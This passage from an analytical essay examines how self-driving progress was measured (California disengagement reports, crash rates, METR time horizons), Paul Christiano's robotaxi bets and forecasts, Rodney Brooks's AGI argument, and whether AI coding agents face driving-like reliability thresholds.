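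Some jumps in ability may also be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous metrics. Performance still began to improve only after the models' training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain point. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others. Only measurements of driving can therefore show whether driving software improved steadily in the years when it earned nothing.

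### Disengagement reports

For years the best-known measurements came from California, which required companies testing automated cars to report their disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes over or the system switches itself off because of a failure or a safety concern. According to Claims Journal (2020), these reports were then the only standardised public measure of the technology.

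Disengagement reports show progress before companies had much to sell. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the lowest rate that any company achieved fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles in 2018, about half the previous year's rate.

It is tempting to compare such figures with the rate for human drivers, which the same 2021 paper puts at 4.7 crashes per million miles. But most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, so the comparison can make the cars look much worse than they were. The figures have other flaws as well:

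- **Companies count differently.** The robotaxi commentator Brad Templeton calls disengagements a "messy statistic" in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, because teams report different things and some disengagements matter much more than others.
- **Caution looks like failure.** A safety driver who takes over early makes the company's figures worse. Templeton (2019), in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, warned that this could push companies into unsafe behaviour.
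- **Easy routes look like skill.** A company can improve its rate by testing on simpler streets, as the law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* points out.
- **The best cars drop out.** The reports cover only test miles. Reported miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo moved from testing to commercial service, according to SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*.

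By 2025 the last flaw had become severe. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles in California that year, according to Consumer Watchdog, fewer than its whole fleet was driving each week by early 2026. The same data show that Nuro, a smaller developer, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. We can't tell from the totals whether Nuro's software got worse or the company started testing on harder roads.

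California has since changed its rules. Companies will report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency says companies and others wanted system failures reported instead of disengagements so that routine deactivations would not dominate the data.

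Simulation is another way to separate serious disengagements from trivial ones. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulated what would have happened if its safety drivers had not intervened, then counted the simulated collisions together with the real ones over 6.1 million miles. The results depend on how realistically the simulator predicts the behaviour of other road users, but they at least measure collisions rather than disengagements.

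### Crash rates and time horizons

Crash rates come closest to measuring what passengers and regulators care about. An IIHS study found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. This is useful support for Waymo's own figures because IIHS is independent of the company.

Crash rates take a long time to measure reliably. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's analysis up to June 2026 covered 270 million miles. Confirming a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many miles, so a company needs to run a large fleet before it can show that its cars are safe enough to justify one. Until then, researchers have to rely on more frequent events, such as simulated collisions and hard braking.

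METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares driving with other uses of AI on a single scale, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. For driving, METR used crowd-sourced data on how far Tesla's FSD travels between disengagements. It converted miles into minutes by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and counted a drive as a success if nobody had to take over.

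FSD's time horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions. METR found no field in which progress had stalled. The driving data are weak because owners may use FSD mainly where they expect it to work. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the necessary figures.

These measurements imply very different rates of improvement. The table converts each of them into the time needed for one nine.

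| Evidence | Change | Time per nine |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's recollection of Tesla, 2017 to 2022 | Two or three nines in five years | 1.7 to 2.5 years |
| Waymo's disengagements, 2017 to 2018 | One per 5,600 miles to one per 11,017 | 3.4 years |
| Tesla's FSD, from METR | Doubling every 20 months | 5.5 years |
| Lowest disengagement rate in California, 2016 to 2019 | 195 per million miles to 76 | 7.3 years |

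The thought experiment's rate of two years per nine is at the fast end of this range. At METR's rate for FSD, the driving system would first earn income after nearly 28 years instead of ten. The rows count different kinds of failure, so they can't be used to determine how fast driving software improved, but they all show improvement during years when robotaxis earned almost nothing. METR notes that Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, long before it had significant revenue, though the meaning of that claim is unclear.

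A 50% time horizon is itself a poor guide to threshold-valued tasks, because few people would buy a system that fails half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR also calculated horizons at 80% reliability and found that they were about five times shorter. If failures occur at a constant rate, with an average of m hours between them, the horizon at reliability r is

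horizon = m × ln(1/r)

A driver who has an injury crash every 61,000 hours has a 50% horizon of about 42,000 hours, or nearly five years of nonstop driving. The same driver's 99.9999% horizon is less than four minutes. A system can therefore have a long horizon by the usual 50% measure and still be useless for a short task that demands extreme reliability. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives reliability as one reason AI systems that could do hour-long benchmark tasks had not automated many shorter real ones.

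### Christiano's lost bets

In early 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. He gave the outcome a 60% chance in April 2016, but by 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%.

He lost because, by July 2023, only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly met the standard. His dozen lost bets all depended on much the same event, so they amount to roughly one wrong forecast.

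Looking back that month, Christiano thought that he should have put the chance at 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He drew several lessons:

- The gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than performance on academic benchmarks suggests.
- Sceptical expectations deserve somewhat more trust, though one missed forecast at roughly even odds justifies only a small change.
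- Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance and on not making mistakes in rare moments, so it is a poor model for most jobs.

He also disputed the common story that experts had been wildly optimistic. Most of the people he consulted in 2016 thought a 50% chance was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars were even more doubtful.

In the same month Christiano made a new forecast. His median estimate was that within two and a half years, by about January 2026, a member of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. If the service also had to cover more than half of a city's commutes, his median was three and a half years.

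The simpler forecast was close. On 24 February 2026, Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026). The other six were Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin (TechCentral.ie, *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities*, 2026). Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities, so counting only Waymo, and each metropolitan area once, the tenth large city was Nashville, where Waymo began carrying public riders in April (Waymo, 2026).

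That is about three months after Christiano's median date. But Waymo was still inviting riders in stages, so the size of the error depends on what counts as "a member of the public". Waymo opened its service to everyone in Nashville in June, in Dallas in August, and in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October. If the phrase means that anyone can ride, the forecast was probably off by several more months. Either way this is a good result, though a single forecast, accurate or not, is weak evidence of a forecaster's judgement.

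The original bet did not require large cities, so Waymo met its terms in February 2026, two years and seven months after the deadline. Christiano had allowed a little over seven years, and it took about ten.

Thresholds also hide progress when we count cities. Waymo launched in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2024, according to EVMagz. By September 2026 it was in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Someone counting Waymo's cities in mid-2023 would have seen no growth for about three years and might have concluded that the technology was stuck.

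### Late robotaxis as a warning about AI

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a much broader conclusion from the delays. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in every area, cannot arrive before self-driving does, because such a system could drive a car. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project, expected driverless cars to spread onto the roads over 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off, and probably much further, because he considered driving "a very low bound".

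Brooks was right about the cars in the short term. Elon Musk had predicted that a million Teslas would be able to drive themselves in 2020, while Brooks predicted that Tesla would have no driverless taxis by the end of that year. Brooks also recognized that good average performance does not ensure good performance in rare situations, which was an important cause of the delay.

His inference about AGI is weaker. A reader pointed out that Urmson had expected small deployments within five years, followed by a gradual phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that the early services would operate only in limited areas, and they do. But a phase-in also includes the time needed to build cars and extend the service to new places, so its length doesn't show when software first becomes able to drive.

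The argument also assumes that driving is easier than other things people do. Christiano thought driving might be as hard as engineering or science, because evolution has made people extremely good at perceiving the world and reacting quickly. Whatever the delays imply about when a system will be able to do everything, they don't set an earliest date for a system that can draft a contract but cannot drive.

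Bayes' rule shows how much late robotaxis should change someone's mind about drafting tools. Consider two hypotheses:

- **General barrier:** unreliability will keep AI from being worth much in most kinds of work.
- **Threshold barrier:** unreliability will do this only in threshold-valued tasks, such as driving a taxi.

After learning that robotaxis are late, the odds become

new odds = old odds × P(late, if general barrier) / P(late, if threshold barrier)

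The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose robotaxis had a 95% chance of being late under the general barrier and an 80% chance under the threshold barrier. The ratio is 1.19, so someone who began at even odds should raise the probability of a general barrier from 50% to only 54%. If the chance under the threshold barrier were 20% instead, the probability would rise to 83%.

Early sales of drafting tools distinguish these hypotheses much better. Suppose the chance that people would pay for error-prone drafting tools was 10% under the general barrier and 90% under the threshold barrier. If we treat both facts as independent under each hypothesis, together they reduce the probability of a general barrier to about 12%.

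The probabilities are invented, and the 80% is the most suspect, because anyone can say after a delay that their theory predicted it. The doubts Christiano heard in 2016 give it some support, because they show that informed people expected robotaxis to take a long time even before the delay. Robotaxis were also held back by rare events on the road, the limited computing power that fits in a car and unsettled questions of liability, and we can learn little about drafting tools from any of these.

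For the same reason, Waymo's recent expansion, which has brought its driverless taxis to more than a dozen cities, is weak evidence that a language model can safely send legal advice without anyone checking it first.

### Does production software need the reliability of a car?

The likelihood ratio is small only if coding and driving differ as much as the threshold hypothesis assumes. Karpathy doubts this for some software. He told Patel that casual programming can tolerate failures but that production software, which other people rely on, is more like driving. A single mistake can create a security hole and expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. He argued that the harm from a software failure is "almost unbounded", unlike the harm from a bad car crash.

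If Karpathy is right, coding agents still have their own march of nines ahead, and their early sales came partly from work that didn't require that level of reliability. The agents' speed makes the problem worse. Patel put the human rate at about one driving mistake every seven years and observed that a coding agent would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. If an agent made one catastrophic mistake per seven years of human-paced work, a thousand agents running continuously at that pace would make one about every two and a half days.

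Christiano had already answered a version of this objection in 2023. He argued that software engineers can write tests and think carefully about their code, whereas drivers make a long sequence of snap judgements that they can't check. He thought it was a mistake to expect reliability problems to hold back the automation of software engineering as much as they had held back driverless cars.

Suppose one in 100 of a coding agent's changes contains a serious error. Automated tests catch 90% of these errors, a reviewer catches 90% of the rest, and a trial release to a few users catches 90% of what remains. Only one change in 100,000 then reaches all users with a serious error. With these checks, an agent that is 99% reliable can be part of a process that is 99.999% reliable. A supervised car has only one check, the driver, who may have about three seconds to act.

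Time-consuming checking would not by itself make coding threshold-valued. Under the earlier definition, if the reviewer catches every error, a task is threshold-valued only when prompting and checking take at least 94% as long as doing the work by hand. Reviewers of payment software may be very thorough, but few tasks would take as long to check as to write.

Different checks may miss the same errors, as when one AI model reviews another's work. For example, a program with a security hole may pass every test, because tests mostly confirm that a program does what it should. It may also satisfy its reviewer and work perfectly for every trial user. An attacker, however, looks for the case that nobody tested. If the attacker steals data, engineers can't get it back by repairing the program.

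Karpathy's objection is therefore strong for software whose failures are both hidden and irreversible, such as the code that protects medical records. Christiano's reply is stronger for most other production software, where an error shows up as a broken page or a wrong total and engineers can restore the previous version.

Patel also suggested that much of the time spent on driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now bring to any new task. Moving AI into another profession might then be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city than starting again. Karpathy was not convinced, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps in their abilities.

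Neither Karpathy nor Christiano measured how often ordinary checks catch the most damaging errors. A company could do so by planting known security holes in a random sample of AI-written changes without telling the reviewers, then removing any that went undetected before releasing the code. If reviewers and tests caught nearly all of them, automating security code would be more like automating drafting than automating driving. If they missed many, the company would need an agent that rarely creates such holes, and it couldn't tell from growing sales of coding agents whether it had one.
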